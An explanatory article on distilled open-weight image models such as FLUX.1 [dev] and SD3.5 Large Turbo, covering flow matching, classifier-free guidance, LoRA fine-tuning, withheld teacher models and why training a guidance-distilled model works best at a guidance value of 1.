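# Distilled open-weight image models: what distillation withholds, and how far fine-tuning and de-distillation recover it

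## How image models are trained, guided and fine-tuned

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Several companies publish their models as checkpoints, which are files of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download these models, run them and train them further. Hobbyists and businesses often train them further to add a particular face, a product, a drawing style or a whole genre that the developer left out.

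Since 2023, developers have increasingly published distilled checkpoints. A distilled model (the student) is trained to imitate another model (the teacher) and usually runs much faster. Some developers kept the teacher private. The best-known example is FLUX.1, a model family from Black Forest Labs, and many of its users concluded that nobody could properly fine-tune the public versions. To judge that claim, we need to know what an image model learns in ordinary training and what distillation then changes.

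### From noise to an image

Most current image models learn by flow matching. Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *D-OPSD*, a paper on fine-tuning fast models, call it the default choice in the field. Training takes an image x0 and a sample of random noise x1 of the same size, picks a noise level s between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

z = (1 − s)x0 + s x1

At s = 0 the mixture is the clean image and at s = 1 it is pure noise. As s grows, z moves along a straight line from one to the other, and its velocity on that line is always x1 − x0. The network receives z, s and the prompt, but not x0 or x1 separately, and has to predict the velocity. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the squared error of that prediction:

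loss = average of ‖v(z, s, prompt) − (x1 − x0)‖²

The average runs over images, noise samples and noise levels. In practice, x0 is a compressed code for the picture, and a separate network decodes it at the end. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, compared 61 variants of this training. The best variant overall used this loss and drew s more often from the middle of the range, where the prediction is hardest.

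For example, if an image is a single number, x0 = 3, and the noise is x1 = −1, then at s = 0.25 the mixture is z = 2 and the target velocity is −4. A network that outputs −4 has in effect found the image, because z − s × velocity = 2 + 1 = 3. The velocity points towards the noise, so generation has to move against it. The sampler, the program that produces the image, starts from pure noise at s = 1. It runs the network, moves a short way against the predicted velocity, lowers s by the same amount and repeats until s reaches 0.

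Taking one step from s = 1 to s = 0 would require much less computation, but in a real model it produces a blur. Many different pairs of image and noise pass through the same z, and squared-error training teaches the network the average of their directions, as Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) explain in *Flow Straight and Fast*. Suppose the training set contains only two images, with values +1 and −1. Pure noise gives no indication of which image to aim for, so the best prediction aims at their average, and a single full step lands on 0, which is neither image. A short step in the same direction does no harm. The mixture then resembles one image slightly more than the other, so the next prediction shifts towards that image and the path bends towards it. One step would be enough if the path were perfectly straight, but because it curves, the sampler has to follow it in short straight steps.

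Every step requires at least one run of the network. Esser and colleagues found that, compared with 50 steps, a score for how well the image matches the prompt fell by 2.7 to 4.3% at 5 steps and by only 0.1 to 0.2% at 20, with the largest model losing the least. That score depends more on a picture's content than on its sharpness, so the visible damage at 5 steps is probably greater than these percentages. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026), a study of unsafe output from fast models, used the recommended settings of 28 steps for Stability AI's SD3.5 Large, 50 for FLUX.1 [dev] and 4 for the few-step models.

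### Guidance

Sampled in this plain way, a model tends to follow its prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance (CFG), which comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition (for an image model of the present kind, the prompt) in a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict both with it and without it. At every sampling step the sampler then runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

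guided = uncond + w(cond − uncond)

Here "cond" is the prediction with the prompt, "uncond" is the prediction without it, and w is the guidance strength. A real velocity contains many thousands of numbers, but this example uses one. If uncond is 0.2, cond is 1.0 and w is 3.5, the guided velocity is 0.2 + 3.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 3.0. Setting w to 1 would give the prediction with the prompt, 1.0, and setting it to 0 would ignore the prompt and give 0.2.

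The guided value of 3.0 lies well outside the range between the two predictions. If 1.0 is the correct average direction at this point, the flow-matching loss is lowest there, so further training on real images pushes the prediction towards 1.0 rather than 3.0. Guidance deliberately distorts the prediction at sampling time because people prefer the results. Stronger guidance gives better single images but less variety among them. It also doubles the number of network runs, so 50 steps take 100 runs.

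(Some papers, including the original one, write the formula as (1 + w)cond − w uncond. Their w is one less than the w here, and the example above would have w = 2.5.)

In an undistilled model, guidance happens outside the weights, so the user can raise or lower w or turn guidance off, and anyone who trains the model further works with its unguided predictions.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues training a finished checkpoint on new images, normally with the same flow-matching loss. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a new checkpoint as large as the original.

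LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, and training changes only the matrices B and A. If W is 3,000 by 3,000, it contains 9 million numbers, while a B of 3,000 by 4 and an A of 4 by 3,000 contain 24,000 in total. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and can later subtract BA to restore the original.

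Most of the memory saving comes from the frozen weights, because the standard training algorithm stores extra numbers only for the weights it updates. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025), a tutorial from a company that hosts open checkpoints, describes fine-tuning the model on the style of the painter Alphonse Mucha. The training took 41 minutes on one RTX 4090 gaming card, with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits each. The table below compares the tutorial's figures with those of Jiang and colleagues, who ran both kinds of training, and with the advice in Black Forest Labs' training guide for its later FLUX.2 [klein] models.

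| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights updated in FLUX.1 [dev] (Hugging Face) | 4.67 million | 11.9 billion |
| Peak memory (Hugging Face) | 26 GB, or 9 GB with compressed weights | about 120 GB (estimate) |
| Training images (Jiang and colleagues) | fewer than 10 | 25,000 |
| Computing time (Jiang and colleagues) | about 5 GPU-hours, on 1 GPU | about 1,066 GPU-hours, on 32 GPUs |
| Typical uses (Black Forest Labs) | styles, characters, single concepts | specialised domains, new checkpoints |

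The difference in the amount of data is due more to the goal than to the method. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) taught models a single pet or object from three to five photographs. It updated all the layers, which took about five minutes on one data-centre GPU. The 25,000 images in the table were used for a broader goal, to move a whole model towards anime.

Full fine-tuning is also easier to get wrong. *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that it was very sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each update. Too high a rate produced pictures that were blurry or looked like oil paintings, while too low a rate made it hard for the model to learn the data. If a user reports that a distilled model produces badly degraded images after full fine-tuning, the cause may be distillation or a badly chosen setting, and only a comparison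 with an undistilled model can show which.

### Two kinds of distillation

In ordinary training, the target x1 − x0 is computed using an image x0 from the training data. In distillation, the target comes wholly or partly from the output of a teacher model. The student often has the same architecture and size as the teacher and starts as a copy of its weights, so distillation in this sense changes the function the weights compute but need not shrink the model.

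Guidance distillation trains the student to produce the guided result in a single network run. In the example above, the teacher needs two predictions, 0.2 and 1.0, to arrive at 3.0, and the student outputs 3.0 directly. The student can take the guidance strength as an extra input, so that the user can still adjust it. The number of steps need not change. FLUX.1 [dev], a guidance-distilled student of the unpublished FLUX.1 [pro], still takes 50 steps by default, but each step needs one network run instead of two, so an image takes 50 runs instead of 100.

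Step distillation trains the student to cover in one long step what the teacher covers in many short ones, so the student can make an image in 1 to 8 steps. This requires a different kind of prediction. In the example with two images at +1 and −1, an ordinary model given pure noise predicts the average of the two, while a one-step student has to predict one of them. A model that works in 4 steps without CFG needs 4 network runs, compared with 100 for the undistilled model.

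In *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022) distilled guidance first and then reduced the number of steps. They trained a student to match the teacher's guided output at any noise level. They then repeatedly halved the student's step count, until Stable Diffusion could produce good images in as few as 1 to 4 steps.

A model can thus be guidance-distilled without being step-distilled. Step distillation without guidance distillation is less common. Ziv and Sharif point out that few-step students such as SD3.5 Large Turbo learn from a guided teacher and then run without CFG, so they absorb the guidance too. Results from such a checkpoint generally reflect both kinds of distillation, so results from FLUX.1 [dev] are much better evidence about guidance distillation alone.

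### Three tests of trainability

People who ask whether they can fine-tune a model may have quite different things in mind. Three tests keep these apart:

1. Does the model learn the new material, well enough to show it in scenes that the training images did not contain?
2. Does it keep its earlier abilities?
3. Does it keep its speed, meaning that it still makes good images with as few steps and network runs as before?

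For the first test, Jiang and colleagues used a separate vision network to measure the distance between the generated images and the target images (lower is better). They also had a vision-language model rate the likeness in new scenes from 1 to 4.

The second test concerns forgetting, which also occurs in undistilled models. Ruiz and colleagues found that undistilled models from 2022, when trained on one dog, gradually lost the ability to draw other dogs and tended to repeat the poses in the training photographs. To counter this, they added about 1,000 images of the same class, generated by the original model, to the training data. LoRA may also help. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared small add-on methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 language and image settings. Forgetting counts against distillation only if a distilled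 model forgets more than its undistilled counterpart under the same training.

The third test matters most for step-distilled models, which have the most speed to lose. Suppose someone trains a LoRA on twenty photographs of a friend's face, using a four-step checkpoint. If the model then produces a clear likeness at 30 steps but a blurred one at four, it has passed the first test and failed the third. Whether the training succeeded depends on whether the owner wanted to keep four-step generation as well as add the face.

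Jiang and colleagues measured this pattern with objects, pets and styles instead of faces. They fine-tuned FLUX.2 [klein] using DreamBooth-style training and sampled it at its usual four steps. The distance to the target images fell from 0.239 to 0.105, so the model had learned a good deal, but its image quality score fell from 3.51 to 2.55. The score comes from the team's in-house rating model, but the blurry pictures in the paper are consistent with it.

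They also produced the reverse by training the LoRA on the undistilled version of the model and then attaching it to the four-step one. The four-step model stayed fast and quality held up at 3.61, but it barely picked up the subject. The distance fell only to 0.156, and the rating for likeness in new scenes stayed at 1.0, the bottom of the scale.

The second and third tests are hard to separate in practice. Researchers usually check old abilities with a standard set of prompts, run at the model's normal number of steps. A model that now produces blurry images at four steps will do badly on those prompts even if it has kept all its old abilities. Running the same prompts again with more steps, and with CFG where the model supports it, helps to show whether the model has lost those abilities or its ability to produce sharp images in a few steps.

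## Which models were released, which were withheld and why

Outsiders can fairly test how distillation affects training only if the developer has published both the distilled model and its undistilled counterpart. The table below lists the main distilled releases since 2023. Most of the information comes from the developers' announcements, code repositories and model cards (the pages that describe checkpoints on Hugging Face).

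| Release | Date | Distillation | Teacher | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | November 2023 | Step (1 step) | Public: SDXL 1.0 | Real-time generation |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 1 August 2024 | Guidance | Withheld: FLUX.1 [pro] | Efficiency |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 1 August 2024 | Guidance and step (1 to 4 steps) | Not named; the developer published no undistilled FLUX.1 | Speed, for local and personal use |
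| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 22 October 2024 | Step (4 steps) | Public: SD3.5 Large, same day | Speed |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 25 November 2025 | Guidance | Withheld: the FLUX.2 base model | Efficiency |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 26 November 2025 | Step (8 steps) | Z-Image, public from 27 January 2026 | Speed |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B and 9B | 15 January 2026 | Step (4 steps) | Not named; undistilled base versions public the same day | Generation in under a second |
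| Krea 2 Turbo | 22 June 2026 | Step (8 steps) | Withheld, but an earlier undistilled checkpoint is public | Speed and polish |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 15 October 2026 | Step (16 steps) | Not named; base version public the same day | Low latency |

Distillation may also have built guidance into the models that the table lists under "step". Z-Image-Turbo and Krea 2 Turbo, for instance, run with CFG switched off.

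### Stability AI kept its teachers public

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, released SDXL Turbo in November 2023, according to AlternativeTo's *Stability AI unveils SDXL Turbo, a new AI-powered text-to-image mode* (2023). The company's *SDXL-Turbo Model Card* describes the model as a distilled version of SDXL 1.0, trained for real-time synthesis.

Stability AI released SDXL Turbo to make image generation faster. *Introducing SDXL Turbo* reported that the new method cut the number of steps from 50 to one. A data-centre GPU could make a 512 by 512 image in 207 milliseconds, including 67 milliseconds for the single run of the main network.

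Stability AI had already released SDXL Turbo's teacher model, SDXL 1.0, barely four months earlier, as DailyAI noted at the time. Its weights are listed on Hugging Face, according to techfordev's *Text to Image*, a catalogue of downloadable models. A user who found SDXL Turbo hard to train could therefore go back to SDXL 1.0 and lose only the speed. Stability AI also allowed only non-commercial use of SDXL Turbo at first, which gave some users another reason to choose the older model.

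Stability AI released the teacher and student models of Stable Diffusion 3.5 together on 22 October 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The teacher, SD3.5 Large, has 8.1 billion weights, and Stability AI called it the base model. The student, SD3.5 Large Turbo, is a distilled version that needs four steps, and the reason given was again speed.

Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* reports that the developers added a normalisation step inside the network's attention layers, partly to make fine-tuning simpler and more stable. The same prompt can produce quite different images when the starting noise changes, and a vague prompt gives less predictable results. Stability AI deliberately accepted this variation to preserve a broad range of knowledge and styles in the base models. It also encouraged users to distribute and sell their fine-tunes and LoRAs, and companies with less than $1 million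 in annual revenue could do so for free.

Both of these families included an undistilled model, so using the distilled checkpoint was optional. Researchers could also train SD3.5 Large and SD3.5 Large Turbo on the same images and attribute much of the difference in results to distillation.

### FLUX.1 and its private teacher

The founders of Black Forest Labs had worked on Stable Diffusion and on the distillation method behind SDXL Turbo. The company launched FLUX.1 on 1 August 2024 in three variants "to strike a balance between accessibility and model capabilities" (Black Forest Labs, 2024).

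FLUX.1 [pro], the best of the three models, was available only through an API, so customers could send prompts to a server and receive images but could not get the weights. FLUX.1 [dev] was "directly distilled" from [pro] and could be downloaded under a licence for non-commercial use. FLUX.1 [schnell] (German for "fast") could also be downloaded, and its Apache 2.0 licence allowed commercial use.

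Black Forest Labs' code repository, *FLUX*, describes how the models are related more directly, listing [pro] as "the base model, available via API", [dev] as a guidance-distilled variant and [schnell] as a guidance- and step-distilled variant. Users later objected mainly that the two models they could download were distilled and that the one they would have chosen for training was not available for download.

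"Base" here distinguishes [pro] from the two distilled variants, but it probably does not mean that the model had only been pretrained. Black Forest Labs wrote in the launch announcement that it had fine-tuned its models specifically to preserve the variety learned in pretraining. Access to the [pro] weights would have given users an undistilled model, but one that might still have shown the effects of that fine-tuning.

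Black Forest Labs gave efficiency as its reason for distilling [dev]. The model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, lists guidance distillation among the key features because it makes the model "more efficient", and the launch announcement compares [dev] favourably with a standard model of the same size. Guidance distillation does make the model more efficient, in that it halves the number of network runs. The company distilled [schnell] for speed, and according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [schnell]*, it can make an image in one to four steps. The launch announcement does not name the direct teacher of [schnell], though the repository implies that it descends from [pro].

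The licences made the choice harder for businesses. A company that wanted to train FLUX.1 for a commercial product could use [schnell] freely, but [schnell] was the most heavily distilled of the three models. It could ask Black Forest Labs for commercial terms for [dev], which had only the guidance distillation. The public release did not include the weights of [pro]. A business training SD3.5 Large in the same year faced no such trade-off, provided its revenue was below the limit.

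Black Forest Labs repeated the arrangement with its next generation of models. Its announcement of 25 November 2025, *FLUX.2*, introduced FLUX.2 [dev], a downloadable model with 32 billion weights "derived from the FLUX.2 base model". The company did not offer that base model as a product. API customers got two other versions, [pro] and [flex], and could set the number of steps and the guidance strength in [flex].

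The model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, again gives efficiency as the reason for guidance distillation. It also advertises "no need for finetuning", because the model accepts reference images of a character, object or style alongside the prompt (up to ten, according to the announcement). This may well save some users from training a LoRA on a single face or product, but it doesn't replace training that moves a whole model towards a new genre.

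### Paying to train the withheld models

Five and a half months after the FLUX.1 launch, Black Forest Labs began selling fine-tuning of [pro], which it had previously withheld. The company's *Announcing the FLUX Pro Finetuning API*, dated 16 January 2025, offered to let customers train the model on their own material, with as few as one to five example images. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs' new API lets users finetune Flux Pro models* described the service as a way to match a brand's visual style. The German publisher Burda, an early customer, used it for brands including the children's title Lissy PONY.

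A customer could then apply the fine-tune they had paid for to the company's other models, including the newer FLUX1.1 [pro], without further training. A LoRA trained on one model can similarly be used on related models.

The company also reported a user study in which people preferred the results of this service 68.9% of the time over those of other services that fine-tuned [dev]. Equally good services would have scored about 50%. This is good evidence that the company's service was better, but weak evidence that distillation was the reason, because the study compared whole services. The [pro] model was better to begin with, by the company's own account, and Black Forest Labs may also have had a better training recipe than its competitors. The announcement does not give the number of participants or describe how the other services trained their models.

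By the end of 2025 Black Forest Labs was describing its business as "open core". In the FLUX.2 announcement, the company said it pairs open-weight models for the community with paid services for teams that need scale, reliability and customisation, and that it wanted to make open innovation sustainable. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that the company had raised more than $450 million and was valued at $3.25 billion in a funding round announced in December 2025.

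In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026), Black Forest Labs invited businesses to "license FLUX weights", fine-tune them on their own data with help from its engineers, and run the results on their own hardware. Customers of the 2025 service worked through the API, whereas the new offer lets them hold the weights. The offer appears in the list of uses for FLUX 3.1, but the wording is "FLUX weights" rather than "FLUX 3.1 weights", so it is not certain which models are covered. The offer also does not specify whether the licensed weights are distilled.

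### A base to train and a fast version to run

During 2026, it became common for developers to publish an undistilled model for training alongside a distilled one for everyday use. One example is Z-Image, a family of models with 6 billion weights from Tongyi-MAI, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team released the distilled Z-Image-Turbo first, on 26 November 2025. At that time, the *Z-Image* repository listed an undistilled Z-Image-Base as "to be released" so that the community could fine-tune it. The team released an undistilled model on 27 January 2026 under the name Z-Image.

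The developers say that Z-Image and Z-Image-Turbo are for different purposes. A table in the Z-Image Team's *Z-Image* (2025) rates how easily each model can be fine-tuned: "Easy" for Z-Image and "N/A" for Z-Image-Turbo. The "N/A" may only mean that the team did not intend Turbo for training; it is not a measurement. The model card for the undistilled version, Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image*, explicitly gives the model's "non-distilled nature" as the reason it is a good base for LoRA training.

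The model released in January 2026 may not be quite the one the team had promised. In August 2026 the repository still listed another checkpoint, Z-Image-Omni-Base, as "to be released". The developers now describe this checkpoint with the sentence about community fine-tuning that they had used for Z-Image-Base in December 2025. They also call it the most "raw" and diverse starting point, and in their table they rate it below Z-Image for image quality but above it for variety. Someone planning a large fine-tune might prefer it for that variety.

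Black Forest Labs published its first undistilled FLUX models on 15 January 2026, as part of the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] family. The family has two sizes, with 4 and 9 billion weights, each in a distilled and a base version. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* compares the four on an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. The 9-billion base model takes about 35 seconds per image and the distilled one about 2 seconds. The 4-billion models take about 17 and 1.2 seconds. A developer might want to publish both versions because few people would choose the slower base model for everyday use, but someone who trains a model may accept slow test images.

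The card for the smaller base model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, calls it "undistilled" and says it was trained without step or guidance distillation. Yet two months earlier the company had announced [klein] as "size-distilled" from the FLUX.2 base model, meaning that a small student learned from a much larger teacher. If the published base versions were made this way, they are undistilled only in that they use ordinary steps and ordinary CFG, which is what matters most for fine-tuning. The card also describes several rounds of safety fine-tuning before the release of the [klein] models, so the base versions are not raw checkpoints.

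Krea, which runs an image-generation service, released Krea 2 on 22 June 2026 as two checkpoints, Raw and Turbo, according to the Krea (2026) model card. Krea tells users to "TRAIN on Raw and RUN on Turbo". Its example settings for Raw are 52 steps with CFG, which takes 104 network runs, while Turbo needs 8.

Raw is probably the least processed model in the table. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with pretraining, followed by an intermediate stage, fine-tuning on selected examples, training on preferences, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. Raw has not been distilled or given the later tuning that Krea calls post-training. According to ComfyUI, whose software runs many of these models, Krea distilled Turbo from a checkpoint that had already been through reinforcement learning.

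Raw is therefore an ancestor of Turbo but not its teacher, and the two checkpoints differ in post-training as well as distillation. If Raw learns a new style more easily than Turbo, the reason could be that Raw lacks the distillation, the post-training or both. SD3.5 Large and SD3.5 Large Turbo allow a cleaner comparison, because Stability AI describes the second as the distilled version of the first.

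It is also uncertain how well LoRAs trained on Raw work on Turbo. Krea says they work well, and ComfyUI repeats the claim, but neither gives measurements. Jiang and colleagues tried the same approach with FLUX.2 [klein], and it worked poorly. LoRAs may carry over better between Krea's two models, or the results may differ because of what people are teaching, since a style can still look right after losing much of the detail that a particular dog needs.

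Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (15 October 2026) introduced the latest pair, two versions of a model with 5.6 billion weights: a base checkpoint "built for fine-tuning" and a step-distilled one for fast generation. Popular training programs supported LoRA training on the base from the first day. The distillation is milder than in the earlier [klein] models, with 16 steps in the company's speed tests instead of 4. The distilled version takes 0.55 seconds per image on one of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, and the base takes 1.7 seconds at 50 steps.

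Both Klein models are small members of the FLUX 3 family, which also learns from video and audio. Black Forest Labs announced the family in *FLUX 3* (2026) on 23 July, when it was available only in early access. On 2 October the company launched the full FLUX 3 Image model, and gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) reported that open weights would follow within weeks. The Klein models came out less than two weeks later and may be those weights. As of early December 2026, the Klein checkpoints appear to be the only public FLUX 3 weights, and the full-size model seems to be available only as a paid service.

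The new practice gives users an undistilled model, but not necessarily the best one. In 2024, FLUX.1 users had to choose between two distilled versions of a large model. FLUX 3 users can train an undistilled model, but it is smaller than the one Black Forest Labs keeps for its own customers.

### Did developers distil models to hinder fine-tuning?

Some users suspected that Black Forest Labs had distilled FLUX.1 partly to keep them from training it. No developer gives this as a purpose in the announcements, model cards and repositories described above. That is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because a developer may have said so elsewhere, and a company with this motive would have had little reason to advertise it.

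The company's advice to users is more informative. On the card for FLUX.1 [dev], Black Forest Labs encouraged developers to build on the model. In its later code repository, also called *FLUX.2* (2025), it recommends two options for fine-tuning and LoRA training: the [klein] base versions and FLUX.2 [dev], which is guidance-distilled. It recommends the step-distilled [klein] models for real-time use. At least by 2026, then, the company was treating step distillation, but not guidance distillation, as a reason to train a different model. This fits poorly with the idea that it had guidance-distilled [dev] to make training fail, though it might also have recommended [dev] simply because it had no larger open model to offer.

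Preventing misuse could be another motive, since a model that resists training would also resist training on abusive images. But the card for FLUX.2 [dev] describes distillation only as a way to make the model more efficient, and doesn't include it in its long list of safeguards, which includes filtered training data, safety fine-tuning, tests by outside evaluators and filters on prompts and images.

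The grounds for suspicion are commercial. Black Forest Labs kept the model that was probably best suited to training, published two distilled versions, and within half a year was charging customers to train the original. Every user who gave up on [dev] was a potential customer for that service, and someone at the company very likely noticed this.

Black Forest Labs made two decisions. It kept the weights of [pro] private, and it distilled the model it gave away. A business that sells access to its best model has an obvious reason to keep the weights private, whether or not it distils anything, and "open core" more or less describes that policy. The stated reason for distilling is also a good one, since guidance distillation let the company publish a model close to [pro] in quality that took half as much compute to run. The company could have made both decisions without wishing to hinder fine-tuning,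 even if together they left users without an undistilled model.

It is harder to explain why Black Forest Labs did not also publish a smaller undistilled model beside [dev] in 2024, as it later did with [klein] in 2026. It could have done so and still withheld [pro]. The launch announcement does not discuss the possibility. The company may have seen a commercial risk, or, as a new start-up with three models to launch, it may have thought a slower and weaker one was not worth the effort.

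## How guidance distillation affects later training

The way Black Forest Labs distilled FLUX.1 [dev] could have made the model harder to train, whether or not the company intended this. Guidance distillation builds into the weights a distortion that ordinary models apply only during sampling, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to remove it. How much this matters depends largely on the guidance value the user chooses during training.

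### One pass instead of two

The standard recipe is the first of the two stages that Meng and colleagues described. The teacher is an ordinary model that uses CFG. The student starts with the weights that the teacher uses for predictions with the prompt, plus some new weights that let it receive the guidance strength w as an input. It takes in w in much the same way as it takes in the noise level. Each round of training then goes as follows:

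1. Pick an image and its prompt from the training data, and draw a noise level s and a guidance strength w at random.
2. Mix the image with noise to get z.
3. Run the teacher on z twice, with and without the prompt, and combine the two predictions using the CFG formula and the w just drawn.
4. Run the student on z once, giving it the prompt and w.
5. Adjust the student's weights so that its output moves closer to the teacher's guided prediction. The teacher stays fixed.

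For a flow-matching model, the loss is

loss = average of ‖student(z, s, prompt, w) − [uncond + w(cond − uncond)]‖²

where cond and uncond are the teacher's two predictions. (Meng and colleagues wrote the loss for networks that predict the clean image and gave some noise levels more weight than others. The principle is the same, because a prediction of the image can be converted into a velocity.)

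In the running example, where the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 1.0 with it, the student's target is 3.0 when w is 3.5 and 1.8 when w is 2. The student starts out predicting roughly 1.0 whatever w is, so distillation has to teach it how far to move from 1.0 for each w.

The training image serves only to make z, and nothing in this loss pulls the student towards it.

Guidance distillation replaces the teacher's two runs with one, which saves time if the program makes the two runs one after the other, or memory if it makes them side by side. A single student can also learn a range of guidance strengths, and on small ImageNet images such a student performed about as well as students each trained on one strength.

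Meng and colleagues trained their ImageNet student on guidance strengths from 1 to 5, converted to the definition of w used here. They trained their text-to-image student, distilled from Stable Diffusion, on strengths from 3 to 15. They saw little use in training outside the range that people normally choose, so the text-to-image student was never trained on the unguided prediction at w = 1.

### What is known about FLUX.1 [dev]

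Like Meng and colleagues' student, [dev] takes the guidance strength as an input, as Ziv and Sharif describe. The best clue to the rest of its recipe comes from a sister model, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Black Forest Labs' paper on its image-editing models, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) report making that model by guidance distillation, following Meng and colleagues. The company very likely used a similar method for the original [dev] a year earlier, especially since Robin Rombach is an author of both papers. But it trained Kontext [dev] only on editing tasks, so the details of the original recipe remain uncertain.

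The most important missing detail is the range of w, which does not appear to be public for [dev], so outside researchers work from assumptions. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026), for instance, treats [dev] as reproducing the CFG formula exactly and acknowledges that this assumes the distillation worked well.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning works against guidance

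Suppose a user fine-tunes the student with the normal flow-matching loss and leaves the guidance input at 3.5, the value commonly used to generate images. The student outputs 3.0, but the target is now x1 − x0, whose average at this point is 1.0.

The squared error splits into two parts:

average loss = (output − average target)² + a part that the network cannot change

The second part comes from the spread of the individual targets around their average. Training can reduce only the first part, which reaches zero when the output equals the average target. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* includes a full proof. At an output of 3.0 the first part is (3.0 − 1.0)² = 4, so fine-tuning moves the output back towards 1.0, its value before distillation raised it to 3.0.

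The mismatch is the guided prediction minus cond. Under the CFG formula, this equals (w − 1)(cond − uncond), which is (w − 1) × 0.8 in the example.

| Guidance input w | Student's output | Average target | Change that training pushes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | −3.2 |

This happens even if the user trains on exactly the images that the teacher learned from. An undistilled model would barely change, but the student's effective guidance at w = 3.5 would still drift towards 1.0. Its pictures would eventually look like those of an ordinary model with CFG turned off, which follow the prompt loosely.

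New material can make the conflict worse. Suppose the user's photographs show a particular face, and their average target at this point is 1.4 instead of 1.0. An undistilled model would learn to predict 1.4 with the prompt. If its prediction without the prompt stayed at 0.2, CFG would then give 0.2 + 3.5 × (1.4 − 0.2) = 4.4. The distilled student should therefore move from 3.0 to 4.4, but the loss pulls it down to 1.4. Training moves the output in the wrong direction here even though the images are good and the loss falls as it should.

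A real velocity has many thousands of components, and not all of them will behave like this. The mismatch is small where the prompt makes little difference to the prediction, because cond and uncond are nearly equal there, and it is largest where guidance changes the prediction most.

### Why training tools recommend a guidance value of 1

The mismatch disappears at w = 1 if the student learned its task well. Training then changes the output only where the new images differ from the old ones.

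This is why tools for training FLUX.1 [dev] usually recommend a guidance value of 1. In *Guidance Scale for Flux LoRA*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user was puzzled that the company's example command set guidance to 1 when the script defaulted to 3.5. A reply quoted kohya-ss, the developer of popular training scripts, who wrote in August 2024 that a model trained at 1.0 should still need about 3.5 to generate images, "just like the original model".

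The guidance setting is easy to misread because, in an undistilled model, only the sampler uses w, not ordinary training. In [dev], setting the guidance input to 1 during training makes the student produce its unguided prediction, which training then adjusts. The user can set the input back to 3.5 to generate images.

RunComfy's *AI Toolkit LoRA Training Guides* give the same advice for the next-generation FLUX.2 [dev], recommending a guidance of 1 for training and around 2 to 4 for generation. They also recommend keeping guidance at 1 for the preview images made during training. Users can expect these previews to look rather poor even if training is going well, because they show the model without its guidance.

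### What can still go wrong at w = 1

If Black Forest Labs used a guidance range like the one for Meng and colleagues' text-to-image student, its student was never trained at w = 1. The correct outputs at w = 3 and w = 5 are 2.6 and 4.2, and a straight line through them gives 1.0 at w = 1. But a neural network may not follow that line outside its training range, and might output 1.3 instead. That mismatch of 0.3 is much smaller than the 2.0 at w = 3.5, but part of the fine-tuning would still go toward correcting it on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the new material.

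People who try [dev] at guidance 1 get weak images, and it is tempting to take this as a sign that the model never learned that setting. Undistilled models also produce weak images without guidance, though. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Images Talk Back*, report scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions:

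| Model | No guidance (w = 1) | With CFG |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.329 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.348 | 0.689 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], guidance input at 1 | 0.360 | – |
| FLUX.1 with the distillation removed, CFG at 3.5 | – | 0.666 |

At guidance 1, [dev] scores about the same as two undistilled models without CFG, as we would expect if its output there is close to an unguided prediction. This is fairly weak evidence, because [dev] is much larger and might have scored higher than the other two if its unguided predictions were accurate. Models can also get similar scores with quite different predictions.

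Anyone with the weights could test this more directly, without any training, by measuring the flow-matching loss on varied real images at several values of w. If the student's predictions follow the CFG formula, the loss should be lowest near w = 1 and rise on either side. A minimum at w = 2, for example, would mean that training at w = 1 still had a mismatch to correct.

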